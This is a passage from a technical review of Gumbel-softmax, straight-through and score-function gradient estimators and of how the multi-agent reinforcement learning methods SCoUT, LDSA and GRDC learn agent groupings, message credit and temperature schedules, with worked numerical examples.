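**Soft samples.** The rest of the system receives the blended sample, and the gradient flows back through it. SCoUT builds its affinity matrix from such samples. In this example, suppose a blend earns the weighted average of the three rewards. At τ = 10, the draw in the table gives an estimate of 0.066, and a draw with equal noise for all groups gives 0.062. These estimates are close to each other but only about a third of the true value. At τ = 0.5, the same two draws give 1.00, which is far too high, and 0.058, which is far too low. Lowering the temperature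 typically reduces bias and increases variance.

*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows this trade-off in a random walk whose true gradient can be calculated. At a temperature of τ = 0.1, the average estimate was accurate but individual estimates varied widely. At τ = 1, the estimates varied little, but their average moved further from the true gradient as the walk went on. Over 50 steps, τ = 0.5 did well on both measures. The researchers were interested in simulations with similar discrete choices, including an economic model in which agents decide whether to stay at their firm, join another or start their own.

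The **straight-through** method passes a one-hot vector for the winning group to the rest of the system, but uses the slopes of the soft sample in the backward calculation. LDSA uses this method, so its agents commit to one subtask during training and the choice still gets a gradient. The mismatch between the two passes biases the gradient. According to an analysis in *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, this bias remains even when the logits strongly favour one option.

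An older version of straight-through omits the noise from the backward pass and uses the slopes of the plain probabilities. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues explain that this version's bias is small when the outcome depends almost linearly on the choice, because the outcome of an average choice is then close to the average outcome. In LDSA, an agent's value is linear in its one-hot vector, but it then passes through a non-linear mixing network and a squared error, so the condition holds only in part. LDSA should still avoid the growing error of the random walk, because its training compares predictions one step apart and does not send gradients through a long chain of choices.

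The **score function** method, also called REINFORCE, needs no gradient through the reward. It draws one group and multiplies the reward by the slope of that group's log-probability. In the example, the slope for group 2's logit is 0.896 if the agent draws group 2 and −0.104 if it draws another group. The estimate is therefore 10.7 if the agent draws group 2, −1.04 if it draws group 1 and −0.84 if it draws group 3. Weighted by how often each occurs, these estimates average exactly 0.196, the true gradient, so the method is unbiased. But their standard deviation is 3.6, about 18 times the true gradient.

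Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the estimates vary much less. With a baseline of 10, the three estimates become 1.79, 0 and 0.21. The average is still 0.196, and the standard deviation falls to 0.55. SCoUT also subtracts a baseline to get the advantage that multiplies its grouping term.

*Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (De Smet, Sansone and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2023) presents an unbiased method for estimating the gradient in the noisier case of many independent choices. The method takes each choice in turn, tries every option for it and samples the rest. Its variance is provably never higher than that of REINFORCE. For 100 agents and ten groups, it would have to evaluate up to 1,000 team outcomes for each sample. That might be practical if a critic could score whole assignments, but not if the system had to replay the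 game each time.

### What comparisons of estimators found

Jang and colleagues tested the three methods on images of handwritten digits, using networks that made 20 internal choices among ten options each. In completing the lower half of a digit, soft samples reached a loss of 59.0, straight-through 59.7 and the score function 73.1, where lower is better. In modelling whole digits, the losses were 101.5, 107.8 and 110.6 respectively. Using a more elaborate baseline called MuProp lowered the score function's losses to 63.0 for completing digits and 107.0 for modelling them, slightly better than straight-through on the second task.

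Later work has mostly tried to improve the straight-through estimator. The older version estimates the difference between two options from the slope at the sampled option alone. ReinMax averages the slopes at both options, as the trapezium rule does for the area under a curve. This reduces the bias but raises the variance. In one test by Wang and Bui, the standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the older straight-through estimator. Their own method, ReinMax-Rao, lowers the variance by averaging over several draws of noise, but adds some bias.

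The table gives their losses on held-out digit images for three sizes of network. "8 × 4" means four choices with eight options each.

| Estimator | 8 × 4 | 8 × 16 | 64 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through without noise | 137.01 | 114.81 | 115.45 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 128.72 | 101.37 | 106.03 |
| Gapped straight-through | 129.15 | 101.27 | 105.34 |
| ReinMax | 127.27 | 100.73 | 103.35 |
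| ReinMax-Rao | 126.60 | 100.74 | 102.76 |

The Gumbel noise matters more here than any later refinement. At all six sizes Wang and Bui tested, the best estimator improved on LDSA's method by only 1 to 3 per cent. ReinMax-Rao did best where each choice had the most options, which they take as a sign that low variance matters more in large problems. This might favour low-variance methods for grouping many agents. However, their comparison leaves out REINFORCE, and it uses digit images, which are a much steadier target than the reward of a team that is still learning.

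Changing the estimator made more difference in a multi-agent test. In *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) studied MADDPG, an actor-critic method that trains its actors with the critic's slope with respect to their actions. Discrete actions have no such slope, so MADDPG uses straight-through Gumbel-softmax, normally at a temperature of 1. Researchers who had earlier benchmarked MADDPG found that it did poorly in grid worlds and suspected this estimator's bias.

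Tilbury and colleagues tried four replacements on nine grid-world tasks. The most successful was gapped straight-through, which replaces the noise in the backward pass with fixed adjustments. It raises the chosen option's logit to match the highest, then lowers any other logits that are too close to it. If the example agent draws group 2, its logits change from 2.7, 0.6 and −0.3 to 1.7, 2.7 and −0.3. Every draw of group 2 then gives the same slopes, regardless of the winning margin.

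The choice of estimator made little difference on the easiest tasks, but with four robots in a simulated warehouse, gapped straight-through raised the best return from 2.68 to 4.16 and more than doubled the average return over training. On a food-gathering task with four agents and five items of food on a 15 × 15 grid, it raised the best return from 0.33 to 0.48. Lowering the temperature achieved 0.46 on that task with no extra computation, whereas gapped straight-through took about 2.5 times as long to compute. Each result is an average of only five training runs.

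Starting with a high temperature and lowering it did worse than a fixed temperature of 1 on most tasks. Tilbury and colleagues had expected a high temperature to encourage exploration early in training. But their formula adds the noise before dividing by the temperature, and the agents take the highest-scoring option, so the temperature doesn't change which action they take for given logits. The high starting temperature would therefore have added bias without increasing exploration as intended. Tilbury and colleagues suggest that they may also have chosen poor start and end temperatures.

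The experiments used these estimators to choose actions, not groups, so the gains may not carry over to LDSA or SCoUT. The results do show that the best estimator for modelling images is not always the best for training agents. Gapped straight-through was clearly ahead in MADDPG but did about as well as the standard method on Wang and Bui's digit images.

### A mismatch in SCoUT's grouping term

SCoUT combines soft samples with a score-function term. For each agent, the term is −A × Σ Y log P_τ, where the sum runs over the groups, A is the advantage, Y is the agent's soft sample, and P_τ is the softmax, without noise, of the agent's logits divided by τ. Vora and colleagues call this a score-function objective, but their published formulas imply that it does not give an exact score-function gradient. They do not report this conclusion or the effects described next, which are inferred from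 the formulas.

An exact term would draw a single group from P_τ and use the log-probability of that group. SCoUT's sample differs from this in two ways. It is a blend of groups, and its winner follows the softmax at temperature 1, whatever τ is. For the example agent, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | P_τ | How often each group wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 |
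| 1 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 |

The two columns agree only at τ = 1, and even there the term is inexact because Y is a blend of groups rather than a draw of one group.

The size of the error depends on the average of Y. If training treats Y as a fixed number in this term, as the standard rule does with its sample, minimising the term moves each logit in proportion to A × (Y − P_τ) / τ. In an exact version, Y − P_τ would average zero over many draws, so subtracting a baseline would not change the average update. SCoUT comes close to this at τ = 10, because heavy blurring brings the average of Y near P_τ. At τ = 0.5, the average weight on group 1 is at most about 0.85, while P_τ gives it 0.98. A positive advantage would then tend to lower the agent's score for its favourite group, and a negative one would tend to raise it.

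This mismatch matters because SCoUT calculates A without using the group the agent drew. An exact term would therefore average zero, and the agent would learn nothing from it, so any average push from SCoUT's term comes from the mismatch. The agents can still learn useful groups because other parts of the training objective also adjust the logits. The ablations in Pursuit removed either grouping as a whole or the credit for individual messages, so they do not measure how much SCoUT's term contributes.

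One remedy would be to draw a separate hard group for this term, adding the noise after dividing the logits by τ. Another is to keep the soft sample but use its true probability density, which Jang and colleagues derived. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) proposes using this density to train language models that reason with weighted blends of words instead of single words.

Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SofT-GRPO*, train such models with a simpler likelihood. They record the noisy scores that produced each blend. After an update changes the model's log-probabilities, the same scores imply different noise. The Gumbel density of that noise gives the likelihood of the scores under the updated model. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) uses the same method.

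For the example agent, this likelihood has a slope of 1 − e^−ε with respect to each logit, before multiplying by the advantage. Noise values of −0.3, 1.9 and 0.4 give slopes of −0.35, 0.85 and 0.33. Each slope has an expected value of zero because e^−ε is the waiting time from the Gumbel-max derivation, which averages 1. The formula does not include the temperature, so changing it during training would not create a mismatch.

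In tests on language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Zheng and colleagues found that their method beat ordinary word-by-word training by 0.13 percentage points on a single attempt and by 2.19 points when a model had 32 attempts. An earlier method that added a different kind of noise to the blended words had lost accuracy on single attempts. Zheng and colleagues attribute that loss partly to a poor match between the noise and the model's predictions. Their experiments involved one model choosing words, so they don't show how much an exact term would improve SCoUT's groups.

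## What the groups are used for and what trains them

A group assignment is a table of weights that has an effect only when another part of the system uses it. SCoUT uses the weights to influence whom an agent writes to, LDSA uses them to choose which policy an agent follows, and GRDC uses them to decide which agents can exchange messages. Two agents in the same group may therefore be likely to write to each other in one system and follow the same policy in another. The training signals also differ, and only some of them reward agents for helping each other.

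### Choosing whom to write to

In SCoUT, each agent's policy network scores every possible recipient. During training, SCoUT adds log(G + ε) to that score, where G is the affinity between sender and recipient and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when the affinity is zero. A softmax then exponentiates the totals and normalizes them into probabilities, so adding the logarithm effectively multiplies a recipient's chances by its affinity.

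Agent A in the earlier four-agent example has affinities of 0.74 with B, 0.34 with C and 0.18 with D. The table gives the probability that A writes to each of them, ignoring ε and any messages A sends to itself.

| Recipient | Equal scores, in training | Equal scores, after training | D's score 2 higher, in training | D's score 2 higher, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
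| C | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The bias makes A more likely to choose B but doesn't exclude any agent. If A's own score for D is high enough, D becomes the most likely recipient despite having the lowest affinity.

SCoUT drops both the groups and the bias after training. A then keeps writing to B only if A has learned to score B above other recipients. Judging from the formulas, the bias could slow this learning, because updates barely change the scores once the bias makes one recipient almost certain to be chosen. The bias is also strongest late in training, when a low temperature makes the assignments nearly one-hot.

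Vora and colleagues keep the bias differentiable, so the choice of recipient can in turn help train the groups. If a message from A to B receives positive credit, the update makes A more likely to write to B, partly by increasing the affinity between them.

### Sharing a policy or a message channel

In LDSA, an agent's subtask group determines how it acts. All agents share a network that summarises their histories, and each subtask has its own final layer that turns the summary into a value for every action. A small decoder network generates that layer's weights from the subtask's vector. LDSA also compares agents with this vector to choose their subtasks, so training that changes the vector can change both which agents join the subtask and how they act.

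Agents that share a policy can still behave differently. Yang and colleagues include each agent's identity in its observations, and Nooshi and He add a learned identity vector to the input of each group's shared network. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), which trains simulated aircraft for air combat, uses one policy for all roles and adds the role to its input as a learned vector. It also gives the role to the critic, so that the predicted reward reflects the aircraft's current role.

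GRDC's roles instead determine which agents' messages an agent receives. An agent's policy receives its own encoded history and a weighted combination of the histories of agents with the same role, but not the role itself. Changing an agent's role therefore affects its action only through those messages. LDSA's agents send no messages, so changing an agent's subtask changes only its policy.

GRDC's restriction is also stricter than SCoUT's bias, because an agent cannot receive messages from other roles, however useful they would be. The restriction does reduce traffic. With 20 agents divided evenly among four roles, each agent receives messages from four others, which makes 80 messages per step instead of 380. Gao and colleagues calculate that GRDC's computation grows in proportion to the number of agents, but they assume that the number sharing a role stays small. Doubling the agents to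 40 while keeping four roles raises the total to 360 messages per step, more than four times as many.

A group can also limit which agents learn from a shared value estimate. *Interference-Aware K-Step Reachable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forms groups around the agents that can reach the most teammates within a few steps, then trains a separate joint value for each group.

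### One predicted value per group

SCoUT also uses its groups to simplify the critic, which uses the global state to predict one value for each group. Each agent's baseline is the average of these values, weighted by the agent's group probabilities. If the critic predicts values of 4, 2 and 0 for three groups, the example agent from the earlier sections, with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.04 at a temperature of 1, has a baseline of about 3.6.

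With 100 pursuers, the critic produces 20 group values instead of 100 individual ones. Having 80 fewer outputs removes only about 5,000 weights, whereas the first layer alone needs about 691,000 if the critic reads the map, which has 60 × 60 cells and three values per cell, as a flat list. The more important benefit is probably that agents pool their experience, since each group value is trained on the rewards of about five pursuers.

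The drawback is a cruder baseline. Two agents with the same group probabilities get the same baseline, even if one is about to catch an evader and the other is far from any. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a crude baseline adds noise to the policy gradient but no bias, because the baseline doesn't depend on the action. However, SCoUT also uses the predicted values to estimate rewards further in the future, and errors in those predictions can bias the update.

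### The pull towards high-value groups

The group values also supply one of the signals that train the groups, the grouping advantage. SCoUT shuffles the group values at random, recalculates the agent's value with the same probabilities, and subtracts the result from the original value. For the example agent, the six possible shuffles give:

| Shuffled values | Agent's value after the shuffle | Grouping advantage |
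|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 3.62 | 0.00 |
| 4, 0, 2 | 3.50 | 0.12 |
| 2, 4, 0 | 2.12 | 1.50 |
| 2, 0, 4 | 1.88 | 1.75 |
| 0, 4, 2 | 0.50 | 3.12 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.38 | 3.24 |

Over many shuffles, each group receives each value equally often, so the shuffled value averages 2, the mean of 4, 2 and 0. The average advantage is therefore P·v minus the mean of v, where P is the agent's list of probabilities and v is the list of group values. For this agent, that is 3.62 − 2, or about 1.6. An agent with the reverse probabilities, mostly in group 3, has a value of 0.38 and an average advantage of about −1.6. An agent divided equally among the groups always has an advantage of zero.

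SCoUT multiplies this advantage by the log-probability of the group weights the agent drew. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect of such multipliers in simple choice problems. A positive multiplier makes whatever the agent just chose more likely, regardless of its quality, and a negative one makes it less likely. The example agent usually draws group 1, and the update then strengthens its membership of that group. The agent with the reverse probabilities usually draws group 3, and the update then weakens its membership. On most draws, agents therefore move towards groups with high predicted value, or settle more firmly in them.

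This happens whether or not the grouping caused the high value. For example, the pursuers in group 1 may happen to be next to cornered evaders. The critic then predicts a high value for group 1 because its members will soon make catches. A distant pursuer that leans towards group 1 also gets a positive advantage, although joining the group brings it no closer to an evader. Testing the grouping itself would require comparing the team's reward with that pursuer in group 1 and with it in another group, which shuffling the predicted values does not do.

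The pull is also less reliable than the sign of the advantage suggests. An ordinary advantage depends on which group the agent draws. For the example agent, it would be 4 − 3.62 = 0.38 for group 1 and 2 − 3.62 = −1.62 for group 2. SCoUT's advantage is the same for either group, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the standard proof that a weight that doesn't depend on the choice cancels out on average.

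In the example, the changes to the agent's score for group 1 cancel out on average in an exact update at a temperature of 1. The agent draws group 1 with a probability of 85 per cent, and the score then rises in proportion to 1.62 × 0.15, or 0.24. The other 15 per cent of the time, the score falls in proportion to 1.62 × 0.85, or 1.38. Weighted by how often they occur, the rise and the fall are both about 0.2. SCoUT's soft samples make the cancellation inexact, and the remainder can push an agent away from its favourite group, as the previous section explained.

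Training the critic may have a steadier effect on group membership. If the example agent's baseline was 3.62 but its later rewards imply a value of 5, the update can reduce the error by raising the group values or by moving the agent further into group 1. Vora and colleagues say that the value objective also trains the networks behind the descriptors, which suggests the update does some of both. Agents that do better than predicted would then move into high-value groups, and agents that do worse would move out. This would sort agents by success, so a group's high value may reflect which agents joined it rather than what they achieved together.

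Such sorting requires agents to have different rewards, which both games provide. Each pursuer that helps surround an evader receives a reward of 5, as does an agent that kills an opponent in Battle. If every agent instead learned from the same team total, the critic could match that total by giving all groups the same value, and the grouping advantage would be zero apart from errors in the critic's predictions. Another part of SCoUT's objective works against the pull by penalising uneven use of the groups.

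### Credit for a single message

SCoUT has a separate communication critic that estimates how much messages help. A message sent at one step reaches its recipient at the next. SCoUT averages all the messages a recipient receives at a step into a single vector, the mailbox, giving more weight to those that resemble the recipient's own message vector.

To credit one message, SCoUT removes it from the mailbox and rescales the remaining weights so they sum to one. If three messages have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first leaves the others with 0.6 and 0.4. The communication critic then predicts future reward with the full mailbox and with the reduced one. If the predictions are 12.0 and 11.4, the sender gets the difference, 0.6, as credit, which makes it more likely to send a message in similar situations.

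*The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes two older methods that apply the same idea to actions. Difference rewards, from 2001, replace one agent's action with a fixed default. COMA, from 2018, compares the action with an average over the alternatives available at that step. SCoUT's version suits large teams because it needs no replays of the game. A 500-step game with 100 pursuers can contain 50,000 messages, and SCoUT can assess each one with another prediction from the critic, though the credit is only as accurate as those predictions.

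Removing messages one at a time can also give senders the wrong credit when the value of one message depends on another. Suppose two pursuers send identical messages and the recipient gets no others. Removing either message leaves the average unchanged, so both senders get zero credit, however useful the information was. Now suppose each sender supplies half of what the recipient needs, so the two messages are worth 2 together but nothing alone. Each sender then gets a credit of 2, for a total of 4. Vora and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture such interactions.

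Teams of language models need a different calculation, because their messages are text and changing one means generating the recipient's reply again. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes C3, a method that estimates how the final result would change if a message were different or missing. C3 needs more computation as the number of messages and the length of the exchange grow. According to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), the straightforward version of such an estimate takes too much computation for long texts. The paper proposes comparisons that need less computation and can often use text the models have already generated.

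### Grouping agents that are useful to each other

The leave-one-out credit trains an agent's decision whether to send a message. To train the choice of recipient, the communication critic also estimates a utility for every pair of agents, meaning how useful a message from one to the other would be. Suppose the utilities of A's possible messages to B, C and D are 1, 4 and 1. Their mean is 2, so A gets a credit of +2 for writing to C and −1 for writing to B or D.

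The edge-utility term uses the same estimates to train the groups. For each agent, SCoUT subtracts the mean from its row of affinities and from its row of utilities, then takes the cosine similarity of the two. A's affinities of 0.74, 0.34 and 0.18 become 0.32, −0.08 and −0.24, and its utilities become −1, 2 and −1. The cosine is negative (−0.24) because A shares a group mainly with B, although C would be more useful to it. Training raises the cosine, mostly by increasing the affinity between A and C.

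Vora and colleagues increase the weight of this term steadily from 0 to 1 over training, presumably because the utility estimates are unreliable at first. Their formulas average this term over the agents but sum the grouping-advantage term over all agents and macro-steps, so a final weight of 1 does not mean that this term dominates.

The cosine depends on the pattern of the utilities, not their size. Utilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01 would push A towards C just as 1, 4 and 1 do. An agent with nothing useful to tell anyone would therefore still be drawn towards some partners, possibly because of noise in the estimates. Because affinity is symmetric, one-way usefulness also produces conflicting signals. If a scout informs an attacker but not the reverse, the scout's row pushes their affinity up while the attacker's row pushes it down.

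The utilities may also partly reflect the existing groups. The communication critic's inputs include each agent's soft group assignment, and the recipient bias makes an agent more likely to write to members of its own group. In Vora and colleagues' tests, more than half of all messages went to other groups, but those messages were spread over many more possible recipients. The critic may therefore have less data on any one pair of agents in different groups and could miss a useful partner. The individual rewards could distort the utilities too. If the critic learns from the recipient's own rewards, a pursuer that is about to make a catch anyway may look like a good recipient.

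### Usefulness and similarity

Only one of SCoUT's two main grouping signals, the edge-utility term, is designed to reward useful cooperation. The other, the grouping advantage, follows predicted reward, which may come from cooperation, luck or a good position. Neither signal directly rewards agents for behaving alike. Similarity affects the groups through the prototypes, because agents with similar histories tend to have similar descriptors.

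LDSA does not measure how much one agent helps another. It trains its subtask choices mainly through the error in its prediction of the team's future reward. Suppose the action an agent took has a value of 3 under the first of four subtasks and 1 under each of the others, and the team's predicted future reward is 10. If the revised estimate is 12, the prediction was too low, so the update moves the agent towards the first subtask, where the action has the highest value. If the revised estimate is 8, the update moves the agent away from that subtask.

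LDSA's formulas therefore train an agent to choose the subtask that makes the prediction more accurate, which may not be the one that brings the most reward. The choice still affects reward indirectly, because better predictions lead to better actions. LDSA performed much worse when subtasks were chosen at random. But agents can share a subtask without cooperating. In one StarCraft battle that Yang and colleagues examined, two agents shared a subtask because both were dead.

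GRDC's roles affect actions only through messages, so its policy objective can reward a role for connecting agents that help each other. But its descriptors favour grouping agents with similar histories and surroundings. In a ten-a-side StarCraft battle, three agents in one role mostly attacked the same three enemies, while agents in another role concentrated on different ones. Gao and colleagues interpret this as cooperation making agents behave alike. We would also expect this pattern if GRDC had given similar agents the same role to begin with, so it doesn't show whether the cooperation or the similarity came first.

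*ExRole* forms roles for language-model agents from records of earlier teamwork. It trains an encoder to predict, from what an agent has done so far, the agent's next action, how useful its later evidence will be and the team's final result. It then clusters the encoded turns into roles, each with its own prototype. A role determines how an agent interacts with the others and which adapters (small sets of extra weights) its language model uses. Two agents can share a role because their records lead to similar predictions, even if they never worked together.

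## How the temperature schedule sharpens the groups

SCoUT's groups can steer messages and baselines only if agents have clearly different group weights. At the start of training they don't, because a high temperature, τ, spreads each agent's weight almost evenly over all the groups. SCoUT then lowers the temperature step by step (annealing), which concentrates each agent's weight on fewer groups. *Elastic Attention* (2026), which trains yes-or-no routing decisions inside a transformer, uses the same order for the usual reasons. It starts with a high temperature so that all options receive gradients and the network explores, and ends with a low one so that training resembles the hard decisions of actual use.

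### Fixed and learned schedules

To model handwritten digits, Jang and colleagues set the temperature τ to max(0.5, e^(−rt)), where t is the number of training steps and r is the rate of decay. The temperature starts at 1 and falls exponentially to 0.5, where it stays. They tried rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001, which bring the temperature to 0.5 after about 6,900 and 69,000 steps. *Beyond Softmax* (Manenti and Alippi, 2026) used the same starting and minimum temperatures with a rate of 0.00003.

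SCoUT lowers the temperature linearly, with τ = 10 − 9.5f, where f is the fraction of training completed. *PolyGLU* (2026), a language model whose neurons choose among four activation functions, also uses a linear schedule, from 1 to 0.1. The shape of the schedule matters as well as the end points. SCoUT's temperature reaches 1 after 95 per cent of training, whereas an exponential schedule from 10 to 0.5 would reach 1 after 77 per cent, leaving over four times as much training for sharp groups.

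A model can also learn the temperature during training. *Variational Routing* (2026) does this in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. A small network predicts a temperature T for each input, and a penalty of −log T discourages low temperatures, so T falls only where a sharper choice fits the data better. In *HQ-VAE*, Takida, Ikemiya and colleagues (2024) describe a similar effect, which they call self-annealing, in a model that compresses images into vectors from a learned codebook. The model picks a vector at distance d with probability proportional to e^(−d²/2s²), and the choice becomes less random as training reduces the variance s².

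If training adjusts SCoUT's logit scale, α, the scale acts as a kind of learned temperature. Without noise, the group probabilities depend only on α/τ, so doubling the scale from 3 to 6 sharpens them as much as halving the temperature, τ. With noise, a larger scale makes the top-scoring group win more often, but a lower temperature doesn't change which group wins a draw. The published schedule therefore describes the sharpness of SCoUT's groups only if the scale stays near 3.

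### Why the temperature stops above zero

When an agent has two groups with equal logits and a draw gives group 1 a weight of y, the slope of that weight with respect to the group's logit is y(1 − y)/τ. If the noisy scores tie, the slope is 0.5 at τ = 0.5 and 25 at τ = 0.01. If they differ by 0.1, it is still about 0.5 at the higher temperature but only 0.005 at the lower one. At τ = 0.01, about 2 per cent of draws supply 96 per cent of the total slope. The average slope is still correct, but training gets long stretches of almost no gradient, with occasional large spikes.

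De Smet and colleagues had this problem when they trained image models with the Gumbel-softmax for comparison with their own method. They started at τ = 1 and multiplied the temperature by e^(−0.01) after every pass through the training images. Gradients diverged until the researchers set a temperature floor of 0.1, which this schedule reaches after about 230 of the 1,000 passes. Even above this floor, they had to remove occasional diverging values that would have ruined the run. SCoUT's floor is five times higher, and it also caps the overall size of each gradient, which limits the effect of any single very large gradient.

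A temperature floor leaves some assignments blurred. With two groups and no noise, a logit gap of 3 gives the preferred group a weight of 0.998 at τ = 0.5, but a gap of 0.1 gives it only 0.55. Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, proves a general version of this for a class of regression models. How closely soft routing approximates hard routing depends on the share of inputs whose top two scores differ by less than an amount proportional to the temperature. Two teams could therefore finish at τ = 0.5 with very different numbers of agents split between groups.

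### SCoUT's schedule in numbers

The earlier example of eight prototypes at right angles and a scale of 3 fits SCoUT's 64-a-side Battle game, which has eight groups. An agent that matches one prototype exactly has a logit of 3 for that group and 0 for the rest. If we ignore the noise for now and write w for e^(3/τ), the agent's top probability is w/(w + 7). Two such agents have an affinity of (w² + 7)/(w + 7)² if they match the same prototype and (2w + 6)/(w + 7)² if they match different ones. The ratio of the first affinity to the second measures how much the groups favour same-group pairs.

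| Temperature | Training completed | Top probability | Same-group affinity relative to different-group | Messages sent within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.16 | 1.01 | 11% |
| 5.25 | 50% | 0.20 | 1.06 | 12% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.39 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.74 | 8.9 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.98 | 200 | 96% |

The last column assumes eight agents per group and a policy that scores all recipients equally. Without any bias, 11 per cent of messages would stay within the group, so the bias has almost no effect in the first half of training. Annealing thus strengthens the recipient bias as well as sharpening the groups, mostly in the last sixth of training. Only about 210,000 of SCoUT's 4 million training steps are below τ = 1, so agents have little time to learn the preference themselves before SCoUT removes the bias.

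The critic's baselines also differ more between groups as the temperature τ falls. If the critic predicts 8 for group 1 and 0 for the rest, an agent matched to group 1 has a baseline of 1.3 at τ = 10, and an agent matched to another group has 0.96. At τ = 1, they are 5.9 and 0.3. Early in training, when τ is still high, the critic can give these agents clearly different baselines only by exaggerating the differences between group values.

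The edge-utility term can shape the groups before they sharpen. Its cosine ignores the size of the differences between affinities, so a same-group advantage of 1 per cent counts as much as one of 800 per cent. Halfway through training, this term has half its final weight while the recipient bias is still negligible, so SCoUT may learn much of its grouping before the groups noticeably affect who writes to whom.

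Noise changes the bottom row considerably. A matched agent draws its best group 74 per cent of the time, whatever the temperature. As τ approaches zero, two agents matched to the same prototype land in the same group in 56 per cent of draws, and two matched to different prototypes do so in 6 per cent. The ratio is 8.9, the same as the noise-free ratio at τ = 1. Cooling below 1 therefore brings each draw closer to a single group but doesn't make agents with the same prototype share a group more reliably. Vora and colleagues compute the recipient bias from the noisy draws, so the share of messages between agents with the same prototype would end up near half, not at 96 per cent.

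### How cooling splits groups in soft clustering

Deterministic annealing is an older clustering method in which new groups appear at critical temperatures that can be calculated. Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez (2026), in *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments*, trace these temperatures to work from 1990. Each data point belongs partly to every centre, with a weight proportional to e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is its distance from the centre and 2σ² acts as the temperature. Each centre moves repeatedly to the weighted average of the points until the centres settle, and then the temperature drops slightly. The method is deterministic because it uses the weights directly, without random sampling.

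At a very high temperature, every point has equal weights for all the centres. All the centres then move to the overall mean and form a single group. To find the temperature at which this group splits, take points on a line with mean 0 and variance v, and nudge two centres apart to +δ and −δ. The right-hand centre's weight for a point at x is

1 / (1 + e^(−2xδ/σ²)) ≈ 1/2 + xδ/(2σ²)

when δ is small. The centre's next position is the average of x times this weight, divided by the average weight. The 1/2 adds nothing to the first average because the points average zero, and the second term adds vδ/(2σ²). Dividing by the average weight, 1/2, gives a new position of δ × v/σ².

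Each update thus multiplies the gap between the centres by v/σ², so the group splits if σ² is smaller than v, and the gap closes and the group stays whole if σ² is larger. With data in several dimensions, v is the variance in the direction of greatest spread, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering* (2020) adds that the centres separate along that direction, and that each later split depends on the spread within the group being split.

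For points at −5, −3, 3 and 5, the variance is 17. At σ² = 20, a small gap between centres shrinks by 15 per cent per update. At σ² = 10, it grows by 70 per cent, and the centres separate and move towards −4 and 4. Each pair of points has a variance of 1 around its own centre, so the pairs stay together until σ² falls to about 1. A method with four centres therefore finds one group when σ² is above 17, two groups when it is between 17 and about 1, and four below that.

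Slow cooling makes the result depend less on the centres' starting positions. In tests on sixteen datasets, Felix Arredondo and colleagues found that deterministic annealing gave results independent of them on all but one. The method does need a small perturbation, because centres at exactly the same point get the same weights and always move together. *Online Deterministic Annealing for Classification and Clustering* (2021) therefore keeps a pair of centres in each group and perturbs them to see whether they separate.

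The theory also suggests what temperature to start from, which matters because cooling from far above the first split wastes time. *Optimizing an Organized Modularity Measure for Topographic Graph Clustering* (2010), which groups the nodes of a network by their links, recommends at least locating the first split before choosing the schedule. Its formula gives only a conservative estimate, based on the worst case.

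### Why trained agents may not split this way

The derivation relies on centres that move to the average of their points. SCoUT's prototypes are updated by gradients instead, so they need not meet at the mean when the temperature is high. At τ = 10, an agent's weights can be nearly equal even when its cosines already differ a great deal, so a group that seems to appear as the temperature falls may have existed for some time.

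SCoUT also lowers its temperature on a fixed schedule. In deterministic annealing, the centres settle at each temperature before it is lowered again, but SCoUT's temperature keeps falling while its agents are still learning to move, fight and communicate.

The largest difference is that the descriptors move. Felix Arredondo and colleagues found that when a network learns its data representation along with the clusters, the representation can contract until the critical temperature falls below a fixed temperature. In the example above, halving all the distances would cut the variance from 17 to 4.25, and the two groups that existed at a σ² of 10 would merge without any change in temperature. SCoUT's cosine similarity does not depend on the lengths of descriptors, but their directions can still bunch together.

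In SCoUT, the groups also influence the descriptors. Agents that share a group tend to exchange messages, the messages change their memories, and SCoUT computes the next descriptors from those memories. An accidental early grouping could therefore reinforce itself, so slow cooling may not remove the effects of a lucky or unlucky start. *Autonomy-Aware Clustering* (2025) partly addresses such systems by calculating critical temperatures for members that may not follow their assigned cluster, but it still places the centres by minimising a clustering cost, not by training agents for reward.

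### Freezing early and staying blurred

A schedule can fail by cooling too fast or too slowly. In the eight-group example, a matched agent's top probability, p, changes with its logit at a rate of p(1 − p)/τ. This rate is 0.014 at τ = 10, 0.12 at τ = 2, 0.19 at τ = 1 and 0.03 at τ = 0.5. The assignment is therefore hard to change at both ends of the schedule and easiest near τ = 1.

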